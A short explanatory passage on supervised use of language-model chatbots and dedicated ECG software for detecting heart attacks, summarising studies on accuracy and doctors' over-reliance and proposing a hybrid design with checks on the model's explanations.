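One argument for using language models under supervision is that conventional ECG software makes many mistakes and many patients have no cardiologist nearby. In the experiment by Novotny and colleagues, correct suggestions helped doctors from other specialties perform as well as those training in cardiology. A language model can also answer follow-up questions and take the patient's history into account, which a printed ECG statement can't. Miranda and colleagues found ChatGPT useful for confirming suspected heart attacks and propose testing it on patients who have a blocked artery without the classic ST elevation.

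The doctors who gain most from correct suggestions also seem to follow wrong ones most often. Unless the model is accurate enough, supervised use is therefore riskiest where doctors most need help. On present evidence, general-purpose chatbots aren't accurate enough for emergency ECGs, though the models released in autumn 2026 may be better.

Dedicated ECG programs have a stronger record than chatbots. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Queen of Hearts found more blocked arteries than either chatbot or the doctors. In *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (2026), ECG software was also more sensitive than interventional cardiologists on difficult ECGs. That study was small, and the cardiologists were not told the patients' symptoms, which they would normally use. A program with a few fixed outputs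 is easier to test than one that writes free text, but doctors can still trust it when it is wrong, and it finds only the conditions it was built to find.

A hospital can use both dedicated software and a language model. In a design like UpDoc's, the software would supply the measurements and the diagnosis, and the language model would explain them and answer the doctor's questions. The hospital would still have to check the explanations for misquoted numbers and for findings the software didn't report.
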